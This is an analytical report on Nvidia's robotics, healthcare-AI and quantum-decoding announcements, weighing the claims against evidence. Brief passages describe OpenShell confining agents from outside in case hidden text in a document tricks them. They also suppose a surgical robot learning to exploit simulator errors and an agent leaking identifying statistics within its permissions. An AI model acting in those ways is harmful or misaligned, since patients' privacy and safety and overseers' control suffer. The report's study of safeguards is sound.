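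An engineer can make a fixed robot arm safe by cutting its power, but a humanoid without power falls over, possibly onto someone. Standards bodies have been drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance actively. In its early commercial work, Digit operated in areas closed off from people, which avoids most of the danger but also rules out many of the jobs that humanoids might do. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia targets robot safety as humanoids edge toward factory floors*, says humanoids must be safe alongside people and intelligent enough to be useful before they can work in factories and warehouses.

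Nvidia's main response is Halos for Robotics, a safety system it introduced in June, as Dotson (2026) reports in *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*. It adapts Nvidia's safety technology for self-driving cars. Deepu Talla, who runs Nvidia's robotics business, put the effort behind it at 18,600 engineer-years. Only records of injuries and near misses can show whether that work makes robots safer. Liang sees Halos as an attempt to make safety certification the way into the robotics industry. If robots with Nvidia's hardware are easier to certify, their makers have another reason to buy it, even if a competitor's robot would be just as safe.

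### "Support American workers"

Nvidia also claims that its partners' robots "support American workers". Rev Lebaredian, an Nvidia vice president who works on simulation for physical AI, argued at the conference that robots can make up for a shortage of labour. 권 reports that he cited 3.8 million unfilled jobs in US manufacturing and 300,000 in construction.

The manufacturing figure is almost certainly wrong. US factories employ fewer than 13 million people, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 400,000 to 500,000 manufacturing vacancies at any one time in 2025. The figure matches a 2024 forecast by Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute, an industry group, that manufacturers would need 3.8 million new workers by 2033 and that about half of those jobs might go unfilled. Either Lebaredian or the article seems to have presented a ten-year hiring forecast as a count of current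 vacancies.

Several hundred thousand vacancies could still justify a lot of robots, and the case is stronger for farms than for factories. According to the Department of Agriculture, the government approved about 378,000 seasonal farm jobs for foreign workers in 2023, up from about 48,000 in 2005. Employers have to try to recruit Americans first. Higher wages might attract more applicants to some of these jobs, though, and a farmer who can buy a weeding robot has less reason to raise pay.

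Studies of earlier robots have found both job losses and job gains. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared parts of the United States between 1990 and 2007 and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots produced 20% to 25% more within four years and employed about 10% more people. But firms without robots lost jobs, probably in part because the adopters took their business. A company that adopts robots can therefore truthfully report hiring more people even when workers across its industry are worse off.

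The effects on health are mixed too. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, found fewer workplace injuries but more drug- or alcohol-related deaths in the US areas that adopted more robots. The injury result fits Nvidia's argument that robots can take over dangerous and repetitive work, but the deaths suggest that some people who lost that work, or feared losing it, suffered.

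All three studies looked mainly at fixed industrial machines. Robots running general models could put the same pressures on people who carry totes, push stretchers or pull weeds, whose jobs fixed machines did little to threaten. The best evidence on Nvidia's claim would come from sites like Flowery Branch, where GXO could compare staffing, pay and injuries before and after Digit arrived.

Takahashi reports that Nvidia is developing courses with colleges and trade unions to prepare people for jobs in AI data centres. The courses teach them to install server racks, fix cabling and maintain power systems. A warehouse worker in Georgia whose totes a robot now carries would have to change trades to benefit, and perhaps move closer to a data centre.

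## AI agents and robots in medical research and care

Rovex's robots move patients through hospitals but don't treat them. The healthcare projects in Nvidia's December announcement are more directly involved in medicine, and include agents that analyse health data, agents that operate laboratory instruments, and robots that may one day perform procedures by themselves.

These projects need very different evidence before they can safely affect patients. If an agent analyses health records and suggests that a gene contributes to heart disease, researchers would have to find the same link in people whose data the agent had not seen, then show in the laboratory that changing the gene's activity has an effect. A drug based on the link would still need years of human trials before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates US drugs and medical devices, could approve it. Most wrong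 suggestions would fail at one of these stages, wasting time and money.

When an agent takes measurements by operating instruments, scientists need to know that the instruments did what the agent recorded and that another laboratory gets the same result. Any drug that came out of the work would have to go through the usual trials.

A surgical robot acts directly on the body, so an error can injure a patient before anyone has time to correct it. Developers have to test the robot on models, then usually on animals or cadavers, and finally on patients with a surgeon ready to take over.

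### Who sets the rules on Verily Pre

Verily Health is a health data company that began inside Google. *Verily integrates NVIDIA AI tools into precision health platform* (Rock-Torcivia, 2025) describes the three products that make up the company's Pre platform. Refinery converts health data into a standard format, Exchange is a catalogue of datasets, and Workbench is a secure online workspace where researchers analyse data together.

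Nvidia calls Pre a "governed intelligence platform". On a platform like this, the organisation that holds the data normally decides who may use it and for what purpose. For example, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) All of Us programme requires researchers to register and to analyse individual records inside its own workspace instead of downloading them, and it bars them from trying to identify anyone. A researcher's AI agent should have no more access than the researcher does, and usually less.

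OpenShell can then restrict the agent itself. A user or administrator writes a policy, and Nvidia says the software checks every action against it, including which program the agent tries to run and where it tries to send data. A policy could let an agent read one folder of genetic data, run an approved statistics program and save a chart, while blocking everything else. If the policy blocks an action, the agent can propose a change, but a person has to approve it. OpenShell also keeps sensitive material with AI models on the user's own machines, and uses outside models such as Claude or GPT only when the policy allows.

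OpenShell's main advantage is that it enforces the rules from outside the agent. Nvidia compares this to the way a browser keeps its tabs separate. An instruction such as "don't share patient data" protects patients only as long as the agent follows it, whereas OpenShell's limits should still hold if the agent misunderstands its task or is tricked by hidden text in a document.

OpenShell is better at controlling where data goes than at detecting what the data reveals. If a policy allows an agent to publish summary statistics, the agent could report that three people in a small county have a rare disease without exceeding its permissions, and a neighbour might be able to identify the patients. To prevent this, All of Us forbids researchers from publishing figures for groups of 20 or fewer people, so somebody still has to check the agent's results. Nvidia's summary mentions OpenShell and Pre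 together but doesn't explain how Verily has connected them.

### Verily's research assistant

Verily is developing an AI Research Assistant that will analyse disease risk, look for genetic changes worth studying and collect scientific evidence about them, according to 杨, who doesn't name the data it will use. All of Us is a likely source, because Verily said in October 2025 that Pre would power the programme's workspace through a partnership with Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Nearly 20,000 researchers had registered to use the workspace. All of Us collects health records, genomes, survey answers and data from wearable devices, and makes a particular effort to recruit people whom medical research has often left out.

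Verily has already used this data to train a model that predicts health outcomes. Research & Development World reports that training took about a tenth as long on Nvidia's H100 GPUs as with Verily's earlier CPU-based approach. Few developers would train a large neural network on CPUs today, so this is an easy baseline to beat. The figure also doesn't measure how accurate the predictions are.

Faster analysis can also produce more false discoveries. If an agent tested each of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes for a link with a disease, and accepted any result with a 5% or lower chance of arising by luck, it would report about 1,000 links even if none of the genes were linked to the disease. Geneticists avoid this by setting a much stricter threshold and repeating the test in a separate group of people. But an agent can run hundreds of versions of an analysis in an afternoon and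 keep the most striking one, so researchers need a record of everything it tried.

A good test would be to check how many of the assistant's suggestions hold up in new data, compared with those of experienced geneticists working without it. 杨 reports no such results.

### CodonFM 5B and silent mutations

Cells read the genetic code in groups of three letters, called codons. Most codons stand for an amino acid, a building block of proteins, and several can stand for the same one. For example, GAA and GAG both stand for glutamic acid, so a mutation from one to the other doesn't change the protein and is called "silent". The mutation may still matter, because RNA, the copy of a gene that the cell uses to make the protein, might break down sooner, or the cell might read it more slowly.

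Nvidia's CodonFM 5B is an open model for interpreting such differences. It has 5 billion weights, five times as many as the previous version. Researchers could use it to estimate whether a patient's silent mutation is harmful, or to design RNA for a vaccine. There are about three codons for each amino acid, so even a small protein of 100 amino acids has more than 10^47 possible RNA sequences, and some will produce much more protein than others. Nobody can test them all, so a model that picks out a few hundred good candidates would be very useful.

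According to 杨, Nvidia says researchers have used the model in work on vaccines, antibodies, peptide manufacturing and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors modify a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer. Therna Biosciences, which develops RNA medicines, is exploring the model.

The account gives the model's size but no accuracy figures. Nvidia's public code for the earlier versions includes tests on mutations that laboratories have classified as harmful or harmless. These tests are a reasonable start, but laboratories often class silent mutations as harmless by default, so a model could score well just by learning to do the same. A stronger test would compare the model's predictions with new laboratory measurements of how much protein each sequence produces.

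EconoTimes' *Nvidia executive says AI agents can help expand healthcare* also reports that Therna used Nvidia technology to design a personalised medicine for a sick baby in three weeks. Therna's chief executive, Nazli Azimi, said this would traditionally have taken years. EconoTimes doesn't mention CodonFM, or whether the baby received the medicine and got better. The comparison with "years" is also generous to Therna, because in 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby named KJ Muldoon with a gene-editing drug that a team had designed, made and tested for him in about six months. Much of that time went on manufacturing and safety tests, which a faster design doesn't shorten.

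### Agents that run laboratory instruments

Danaher, Medra and Tecan are all working towards "closed-loop" laboratories, in which a model predicts which experiment would be most informative, an agent runs it on the instruments, and the model uses the results to choose the next one. According to 杨, Medra's agent, AI Experimentalist, already adjusts each round based on the results of the last.

Tecan, a Swiss maker of laboratory automation, announced on 2 December that AI agents can plan, simulate and run experiments on its machines. OpenShell manages the agents' login credentials, limits outgoing connections to approved destinations and records every access request, including the ones it blocks. Hal Wehrenberg, a Tecan vice president, called this kind of control "no longer a vision". Tecan doesn't name a laboratory that uses the system or report any results, so it is safer to describe the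 project as in development.

Danaher, an American maker of laboratory and diagnostic instruments, is at an earlier, planning stage with Nvidia. Robinson (2026), in *Danaher and NVIDIA Partner to Accelerate Autonomous Science*, writes that the two companies are exploring how to build AI into a small group of unnamed instruments before possibly extending it to others. They are also looking at digital twins of laboratory equipment.

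Kimberly Powell, Nvidia's vice president of healthcare, says the collaboration could help researchers "compress years of discovery into months". Closed loops could save time because an agent can choose the next experiment at any hour, without waiting for a meeting. The savings will be largest where experiments are quick and people are the bottleneck, and smaller where cells take days to grow, since an agent can't speed up their growth.

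Bad measurements are a bigger risk in a closed loop than in an ordinary laboratory. If a blocked tube keeps a drug from reaching a sample, the agent may conclude that the drug doesn't work and plan the next ten rounds without it. OpenShell's log would show only that the agent requested the right step. Scientists catch such faults by including control samples, whose results they know in advance, and by repeating important experiments. An agent with permission to use a machine could also still prepare an unsafe mixture. Tecan says laboratory managers "remain actively involved", but it doesn't specify which decisions an agent has to leave to them.

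### The collaboration with ARPA-H

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) funds high-risk medical research for the US government. Nvidia's summary mentions a new collaboration with the agency on autonomous medical robots, but gives no programme name, budget or timetable. The most likely match is ARPA-H's Autonomous Interventions and Robotics (AIR) programme, which has the same purpose and awarded its contracts in August 2026. The link is unconfirmed because ARPA-H doesn't name Nvidia in its announcement of the awards.

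AIR will spend up to $175.3 million over five years, mainly on treating strokes caused by a clot in a large blood vessel in the brain. The most effective treatment is a thrombectomy, in which a specialist threads a thin tube through the arteries, usually from the groin, and pulls the clot out. Four teams are developing robots to perform thrombectomies, and two others are building "microbots" that move through the body without a tube.

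| Team leader | Project |
|---|---|
| Siemens Healthineers | Robot made from adapted commercial parts, guided by X-ray images and trained partly by trial and error |
| Philips | Steerable tube moved by fluid pressure, with software that learns by imitating experts |
| Magnendo | Robot that moves a magnet outside the body to steer a wire inside it |
| University of California, San Diego | Soft robot that grows along the blood vessel from its tip |
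| Kitware | Simulator for testing the four robots above |
| Stanford University | Magnetic, screw-shaped microbot that breaks up and removes clots |
| University of California, Berkeley | Crawling microbot that takes tissue samples and relieves fluid pressure in the brain |

The Philips team, which includes Johns Hopkins and Boston University, can receive up to $33.7 million, according to Pennic (2026) in *Philips Wins $33.7M ARPA-H Award to Scale Autonomous Robotic Thrombectomy*. Siemens Healthineers' funding is $31.1 million, according to pharmaphorum's *$31.1m ARPA-H funding for Siemens endovascular robotics*. MedTech Dive reports that the company's partners include the device maker Stryker.

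After 24 months, the teams must demonstrate some autonomous ability on a laboratory bench or in a biological model. After 60 months, or around August 2031, they must demonstrate a fully autonomous procedure in realistic models, animals or human cadavers, so a team could meet every target without treating a living patient.

Isaac for Healthcare is the Nvidia technology that best fits this work. Nvidia describes it as a platform for developing healthcare robots, and its tools are much like those of the company's general robotics platform. According to Nvidia, XCath, which makes robots for treating blood vessels, uses Isaac for Healthcare's simulator to train software that steers instruments through the vessels. AIR's stroke teams face much the same problem. Johnson & Johnson MedTech uses Isaac for Healthcare to model kidney-stone procedures. Nvidia is also assembling real training data in an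 open collection called Open-H. The British company CMR Surgical supplied most of the surgical data, as Law (2026) reports in *CMR Surgical outlines role in NVIDIA's surgical robot training initiative*.

A robot may learn to push too hard if the simulated arteries are tougher than those of a frail 80-year-old. AIR addresses this partly through a simulator from Kitware, a US software company that can receive up to $17.5 million. The simulator will model patients' blood vessels from medical scans and score the robots by measures that the FDA has defined. Kitware (2026) mentions the company's own open software and a tool from Johns Hopkins, but not Isaac. If some teams train their robots in Isaac, testing them in a separate simulator would help, because a robot that had learned to exploit an error in Isaac would be less likely to pass.

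Nvidia is also involved in ADVOCATE, an ARPA-H software programme for heart care. In September, the clinical AI company UpDoc (2026) announced that it would lead an ADVOCATE project with Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Hughes (2026), in *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care*, writes that the funding could create a route to approval for later clinical AI.

### Degrees of autonomy and US regulation

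Researchers still rate the autonomy of medical robots on a scale that Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017. At level 0 the robot only follows the surgeon's movements. At level 1 it also steadies or guides them, and at level 2 it performs a particular task, such as a row of stitches, when the surgeon tells it to. A level 3 robot proposes a plan and carries it out once the surgeon approves it. A level 4 robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and a level 5 robot needs no doctor.

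Nearly all robots in operating theatres are near the bottom of this scale. Audrey Lee and colleagues reviewed 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023 and placed 86% of them at level 1. AIR's goal of entire procedures "without direct human input" would mean level 4 or 5. Research robots have come closer to this. In 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins reported that its robot had clipped and cut the vessels of eight pig gallbladders without help and succeeded every time. The team had removed the organs from the animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. With only eight attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 30%.

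The FDA regulates surgical robots as medical devices and has no dedicated route for autonomous ones. Most makers of surgical robots have shown that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which often requires little or no testing on patients. A robot that operates by itself has no obvious equivalent, so its maker would probably have to use one of the FDA's more demanding routes. The strictest, premarket approval, normally requires clinical trials. The maker of a high-risk device also needs permission from the FDA and an ethics board before starting a trial.

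Autonomy also blurs the division in American law between the FDA, which decides whether a device may be sold, and the states, which license doctors. A level 5 robot would be a device that does a doctor's job, so lawmakers may have to decide whether it needs something like a licence. Kitware has a more modest plan. It wants the FDA to accept its simulator as a qualified development tool, so that robot makers can use its scores as evidence without justifying the method each time. The makers would still need to run trials on patients.

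### Specialised care closer to patients

Nvidia says its technology supports "efforts to bring specialized care closer to patients", but its summary doesn't name a treatment, hospital or trial. If the claim refers to the AIR programme, the treatment is mainly thrombectomy at the patient's nearest hospital, and the programme includes no trials on patients. eWeek's *Philips Gets $33.7M to Build Autonomous Stroke Robots* describes autonomous stroke treatment as still years away from patients.

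ARPA-H's *Autonomous Interventions and Robotics* estimates that 335,000 Americans a year could benefit from a thrombectomy, but only 12%, or about 40,000, get one. More than half of Americans live over an hour from a hospital that can perform one. The agency also estimates that every 10 minutes of delay adds 39 days of disability. If the effect is proportional, treating a patient locally instead of an hour away would prevent about 234 days of disability.

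Besides a robot, the local hospital would need X-ray equipment, staff to prepare the patient, and somebody who could respond if the robot tore an artery. Philips has an advantage because hospitals worldwide already have more than 20,000 of its systems for image-guided treatment. A robot would not help some patients who miss out on a thrombectomy for reasons other than distance, for example because they live alone and nobody finds them in time.

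Remotely controlled surgical robots could arrive sooner than autonomous ones. In November 2025 Ricardo Hanel, a neurosurgeon in Florida, operated a robot remotely to perform a thrombectomy on a cadaver in Dundee, Scotland. A remote procedure needs a specialist's time and a good connection, but regulators and patients may find it easier to accept than an autonomous one because a human makes the decisions.

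Some of Nvidia's other healthcare partners already work with patients. Nesa's remote nursing system runs in about 8,000 hospital rooms, mostly in the United States, and the company reports 38% fewer falls that cause injury. Radiology Partners used Nvidia's tools to build models that read chest X-rays, and reports an average improvement in detection of more than 40% across 10 conditions. EconoTimes doesn't report whether the X-ray models also raised more false alarms. Watching for falls is not very specialised care, but these products are stronger evidence that AI is reaching patients than anything in AIR so far.

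### Consent and responsibility for errors

Volunteers in All of Us agree to let researchers use their data for a wide range of health studies, including ones not yet planned. An agent working under a researcher's supervision probably falls within that consent, but many volunteers signed up before such agents existed and may not expect one to read their records. They can withdraw, but this doesn't undo finished studies. A trained model can also retain traces of the data, which is partly why the NIH barred researchers in 2025 from sharing generative AI models trained on its controlled human genetic data.

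Verily addresses such concerns through governance. Culotti (2025) presents its Workbench as a way for research organisations and data providers to control how others use their data. The provider writes the rules, so how well this protects volunteers depends on how good those rules are. All of Us could give volunteers more say by telling them when agents analyse their data and letting them opt out of that use alone.

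Tecan addresses the risk of errors by keeping laboratory managers involved and making every action traceable. After an accident, a log shows what the agent did, but it doesn't settle who should pay. Nvidia leaves final approval of OpenShell's rules to the user, so a laboratory that approved a careless policy would probably bear much of the blame.

The law is harder to apply to surgical robots. An injured patient can sue a surgeon for negligence or a manufacturer for a defective product. If a robot operated by itself, the surgeon could argue that they had no chance to intervene. The manufacturer might also have a defence, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval protects device makers from many state-law claims. An autonomous robot would probably need this approval, so the patient might struggle to get compensation from either. Before the first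 human trials, hospitals and manufacturers could agree on who will compensate patients, perhaps through a fund that pays without proof of fault.

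## Correcting errors in quantum computers

Today's quantum computers make too many errors for most useful calculations, and they need conventional computers to help correct them. A conventional program called a decoder works out which errors have occurred. Nvidia's December result is that decoders run well on Groq 3 LPX, a rack of chips it built for AI, and the company reports gains in both speed and accuracy. Nobody appears to have connected the rack to a working quantum computer yet, but the company Quantinuum has used a decoder running on Nvidia hardware to correct errors during a real quantum calculation.

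### Physical and logical qubits

A bit in an ordinary computer is either 0 or 1, while a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can be in a combination of both called a superposition. Two numbers called amplitudes describe this combination. Measuring the qubit destroys the superposition and gives either 0 or 1, with probabilities that depend on the amplitudes. Fully describing 100 qubits can take 2^100 amplitudes, far more than any ordinary computer can store. Molecules and materials follow the same quantum rules as qubits, so simulating them is one of the most promising uses for quantum computers.

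A physical qubit is an object such as a tiny superconducting circuit, an ion (a charged atom) held by electric fields or a neutral atom held by laser light. Stray heat or a slightly mistimed control pulse can change its state. Howe, Maurya and colleagues (2026) write in *TCBP-JOBS*, a paper from Nvidia, that physical qubits fail about once in 1,000 operations, while useful algorithms are expected to need a failure rate of one in 10 billion or lower. Better hardware alone is unlikely to close this 10-million-fold gap.

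Quantum error correction spreads the information in one logical qubit over many physical qubits. The algorithm works with the logical qubits, which can be far more reliable than the physical ones.

### The error-correction cycle

In the simplest example, an engineer protects one ordinary bit by storing it three times, as 000 or 111. The computer then regularly checks whether bits 1 and 2 agree and whether bits 2 and 3 agree.

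| Bits 1 and 2 | Bits 2 and 3 | Likeliest explanation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | No error | None |
| Disagree | Agree | Bit 1 flipped | Flip bit 1 |
| Disagree | Disagree | Bit 2 flipped | Flip bit 2 |
| Agree | Disagree | Bit 3 flipped | Flip bit 3 |

The computer measures the checks and decodes them, which means finding the most likely error. For this code, decoding only requires looking up the check results in the table. The computer then corrects the error and starts again, before more errors can build up.

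The code fails if two bits flip in the same cycle. If 000 becomes 110, the checks point to bit 3, and the decoder flips that bit, giving 111. The stored value is now wrong, but both checks pass. If each bit has a 1% chance of flipping, two or more flip in about 0.03% of cycles, so the code makes errors about 34 times rarer. A five-bit version fails only when at least three bits flip, which happens in about 0.001% of cycles. A code's distance is the number of flips needed to turn one valid pattern into another, which is three for the three-bit code and five for the five-bit code.

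This is harder with qubits. An unknown quantum state can't be copied, so the computer can't store a qubit three times. It can instead entangle the qubit with two others, which turns a superposition of 0 and 1 into a superposition of 000 and 111. It also can't read the qubits to compare them, because that would destroy the superposition. Extra "check qubits" pick up only whether neighbouring qubits agree, so measuring them reveals errors without revealing the data.

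Qubits also undergo phase flips, which reverse the sign of one amplitude relative to the other. The checks in the table can't detect a phase flip, and using three qubits instead of one makes such an error about three times as likely. Quantum codes therefore need a second set of checks. The check qubits fail too, so a decoder must compare results from several cycles to tell a real error from a faulty check.

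The surface code, the best-studied quantum code, arranges its qubits in a grid. At distance 15, each logical qubit has 224 checks, which can give 2^224 different combinations of results in a single cycle. That is too many to list in a table, so the decoder has to calculate the most likely explanation for the results of each cycle.

### Why decoders must be accurate and fast

A wrong correction can change the logical qubit, as in the 110 example, so every decoding mistake adds to the computer's error rate. An inaccurate decoder can also require a larger computer, because engineers have to compensate with more physical qubits.

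Howe and colleagues describe how large this effect can be for the "gross code", which stores 12 logical qubits in 144 physical qubits and uses another 144 for checks. With Tesseract, a slow but very accurate decoder from Google, the gross code needs 14 to 19 times fewer physical qubits than surface codes of similar reliability. With two faster, less accurate decoders, it needs only 10 times fewer, even though the quantum hardware is the same.

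The computer checks for errors continuously, so a decoder has to process the results at least as fast as the computer produces them. Superconducting computers finish a cycle in about a microsecond, while those that use ions or neutral atoms can take several milliseconds. *Engineering Low-Latency, High-Throughput Quantum Decoders on NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) points out that the amount of data per cycle grows with the number of logical qubits.

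A decoder that processes data more slowly than the quantum computer produces it can bring a calculation to a halt. Some operations depend on a decoded result, so the computer has to wait for it. During the wait, the computer must keep running checks to protect its qubits, and these produce more data to decode. If the decoder needs two microseconds for data produced in one, each wait would be about twice as long as the one before, and the twentieth would be about half a million times as long as the first.

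A decoder that keeps up on average can still cause delays, because one slow answer holds up every operation that depends on it. Howe and colleagues therefore consider the slowest decoding times as important as the average.

Many decoders use belief propagation, which the tutorial *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (2026) explains in detail. The decoder gives each possible fault a probability, then adjusts the probabilities to fit the check results. For example, if a check has failed and one fault is a likely cause, the other possible causes become less likely. The decoder repeats these updates until it has a set of faults that explains every check result. In quantum codes the checks overlap heavily, so the estimates can feed back on themselves and never settle.

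*Improved belief propagation is sufficient for real-time decoding of quantum memory* (Müller, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called Relay-BP that handles this problem better. It performs many simple calculations in parallel, so it suits special-purpose chips.

### Inside Groq 3 LPX

Decoding is a new use for Groq 3 LPX. In August, Nvidia (2026) announced that the product was in full production and that Nebius, which owns the cluster used in the London power trial, would be the first AI cloud to adopt it.

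According to a technical post Nvidia published on 2 December (Nvidia, 2026), the rack holds 16 trays of 16 language processing units (LPUs), 256 in total. Each LPU is linked directly to every other LPU in its tray. Each has 500 megabytes of on-chip memory, which gives a tray 8 gigabytes, enough to hold several batches of check results while the decoder works on them.

An ordinary processor has to wait for a slower memory chip when the data it needs isn't nearby, so the same program can take a different time on each run. LPUs store the data on the chip and follow a fixed schedule, which keeps the delay short and avoids most of this variation. Before the program starts, a compiler (the software that translates it into instructions for the chip) assigns each step to a particular clock cycle, even when the program runs across several racks.

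Nvidia gives a target of about 10 microseconds for a decoder's response. An LPU runs at 1.5 gigahertz, or 1.5 billion clock cycles a second, so it has about 15,000 cycles to produce an answer, minus those that pass while data is in transit. That is plenty for simple updates that run in parallel, but tight for a long search through possible explanations.

The rack also has to receive the data. *Platform Architecture for Tight Coupling of High-Performance Computing with Quantum Processors* (2025) gives the output as one bit per check qubit per cycle, or perhaps 16 bits if the computer also sends the raw strength of each measurement. For 100 logical qubits in distance-15 surface codes and a million cycles a second, that is between 22 and 358 gigabits a second. Each tray has two 400-gigabit network links, so one tray could receive it all.

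### Speed, accuracy and the number of qubits

IT之家's *英伟达发现Groq 3 LPX意外适合量子计算* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, gives Nvidia's main figures without baselines: up to 5 times better accuracy, nearly 14 times the performance and more than 20% fewer physical qubits for useful applications. An AI-generated summary at the top of Nvidia's technical post gives baselines for speed, including one that matches the 14-fold figure. The table also includes a larger figure from November for a different decoder on different hardware.

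| Result | Hardware | Compared with | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 times faster | LPUs | PyMatching, a decoder running on a CPU | Surface code |
| More than 100 times less delay | LPUs | Relay-BP on a GPU | Gross code |
| 14 times faster per iteration | LPUs | Decoders on FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable circuits) | Gross code, apparently |
| Up to 5 times better accuracy | LPUs | No baseline in IT之家's report | Not specified there |
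| More than 20% fewer physical qubits | LPUs | No baseline in IT之家's report | Not specified there |
| Up to 13,000 times faster | One GPU | Tesseract on a CPU | Bivariate-bicycle codes, the family that includes the gross code |

The comparison with FPGAs is the most relevant for speed, because engineers already use these chips when they need very short delays. But it covers only one iteration, a single round of updates in belief propagation. If both versions need the same number of iterations, the full calculation would also be about 14 times faster. The total delay would shrink by less, because the data still has to travel to the decoder and back. The 100-fold advantage over a GPU is less surprising, because GPUs are most efficient when they process thousands of problems at once, and a running quantum computer needs each answer before it can continue.

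"5 times better accuracy" presumably means one-fifth as many logical errors, because a decoder that is already right 99% of the time can't be right five times as often. The technical post's summary calls the error rates only "comparable to or better than" those of leading decoders on other hardware, so the fivefold gain is probably a best case. It would be useful if the baseline is PyMatching, which gives up some accuracy for speed, and remarkable if the baseline is Tesseract.

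The saving in qubits is plausible if the accuracy figure is right. A surface code of distance *d* uses 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits per logical qubit, including the check qubits. It needs 577 at distance 17 and 449 at distance 15, which is 22% fewer. A sufficiently accurate decoder would let engineers use the smaller code without getting more errors. On a Google chip in 2024, each increase of two in distance roughly halved the error rate, and the effect would be greater with better qubits. A fivefold improvement is equivalent to about one or two of these increases, enough for the saving that Nvidia reports.

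These results almost certainly come from simulated errors. Nvidia writes in its technical post that demonstrations of real-time decoding to date have run on FPGAs, CPUs and GPUs, and doesn't list LPUs. It also calls its diagram of an LPU connected to a quantum processor "a vision". Researchers normally test decoders in simulation because they know exactly which errors they introduced and can run millions of trials. But a simple simulation may leave out some errors that occur in real qubits, such as those caused by a burst of radiation that disturbs many neighbouring qubits at once. Decoding on LPX is therefore in development, although the rack itself is on sale.

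### Which computers need an LPX

LPX should be most useful for superconducting computers, whose cycles are very short. Slower machines may not need it. *Real-time decoder for a MegaQuOp quantum computer using a single CPU* (2026) describes a decoder that ran on one CPU and kept up with a modelled trapped-ion computer performing millions of logical operations on up to 408 logical qubits, made from 11,680 physical ones. At that size the decoder had 5 milliseconds per cycle, 500 times Nvidia's 10-microsecond target. Operators of such a machine would have little reason to buy a liquid-cooled rack of 256 chips for decoding alone.

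Another argument for LPX, according to IT之家, is that researchers can try new decoding algorithms without customising the hardware. This is an advantage over designing a special chip, because researchers are still discovering better codes. GPUs have the same advantage. *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms* (2026) puts its decoder on a GPU partly because engineers can replace the decoder entirely in software. LPX would be most attractive for a quantum computer that needs both this flexibility and faster decoding than a GPU can provide.

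### The 13,000-fold speed-up

On 16 November Nvidia announced TCBP-JOBS, a GPU-based decoder that was up to 13,000 times faster for error-correction research. TCBP stands for trajectory-calibrated belief propagation. It uses a small neural network to calculate a more reliable probability for each fault from how the fault's estimate changed during belief propagation. JOBS then uses these probabilities to run many searches for the best explanation in parallel. One of the decoders in the LPX tests also uses TCBP, but with a simpler second stage.

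Howe and colleagues obtained the 13,000-fold figure by comparing TCBP-JOBS with Tesseract's most thorough setting on simulated bivariate-bicycle codes. Against Tesseract's faster settings, the speed-up was 10- to 7,400-fold. Accuracy was similar at physical error rates of 0.1% to 0.4%, and on the largest codes one of the faster settings made up to 4.5 times as many logical errors as TCBP-JOBS.

Rojas (2026), in *NVIDIA, IBM and Fermilab pair GPUs with quantum chips for error fixes*, connects the 13,000-fold figure with a reduction in computing time from 12 weeks to 45 minutes, but these are separate results. The reduction is about 2,700-fold and comes from comparing one GPU with a 64-core server on a benchmark of 24.2 million simulated trials. For researchers, the smaller figure is probably more informative because it covers a whole set of experiments. A team could test a new code in less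 than an hour instead of waiting 12 weeks.

At physical error rates of 0.01% to 0.05%, TCBP-JOBS is less accurate than Tesseract and fails on some combinations of four faults that Tesseract corrects. Engineers hope to build qubits with error rates this low, so the decoder may need improvement by the time they succeed.

TCBP-JOBS is also too slow for the fastest quantum computers. It takes about 4 milliseconds to decode 12 cycles of the gross code, but a superconducting computer completes those cycles in about 12 microseconds. The decoder could keep up with many ion and neutral-atom machines.

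### Real-time decoding on Helios

To correct errors during a calculation, a decoder needs a fast connection to the quantum computer. NVQLink is Nvidia's design for that connection. Nvidia describes it as a conventional computer that runs the decoder, a controller that sends control signals to the qubits, and a network that connects the two with very short delays. Other companies make the controllers. In April, Nvidia's *CUDA-Q QEC 0.6 Enables Real-Time QEC with NVQLink* (2026) announced that any maker of quantum hardware using NVQLink could run Nvidia's library of GPU decoders in real time.

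Quantinuum has published the most advanced result with this equipment. Its Helios computer has 98 physical qubits, each a trapped ion. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026) reports the company's announcement of 2 December. Quantinuum used NVQLink to connect Helios to Nvidia's Grace Hopper, which contains a CPU and a GPU, and ran a calculation that combined two error-correcting codes. One was Bring's code, which saves qubits by storing eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones but is difficult to decode.

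At seven points in the calculation, the next operation depended on a decoded measurement. Each decision had two possible outcomes, so there were 2^7, or 128, possible paths. The decoder returned results in time for Helios to follow the right path. Quantinuum believes this was the first universal, fault-tolerant calculation guided by real-time GPU decoding. "Universal" means that its set of operations is sufficient for any quantum algorithm, and "fault-tolerant" means that its design keeps single faults from spreading into uncorrectable errors.

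In a separate test, decoding cut the logical error rate about 15-fold, from 10.79% to 0.719% per layer of operations. The baseline appears to be the same calculation without the decoder's corrections. If so, the figure measures the benefit of error correction, and a CPU that produced the same corrections in time would have achieved the same reduction. Quantinuum has used CPUs for real-time decoding since 2021 and expects to need GPUs as its computers grow.

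The remaining errors are far too common for a long calculation. At 0.719% per layer, about half of all attempts would contain an error after 100 layers. EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding for Quantum Fault Tolerance* (2026) reports that Quantinuum's paper describes the work as a small-scale demonstration, and that the final decoding for its most complex test took place offline, after the quantum computer had finished.

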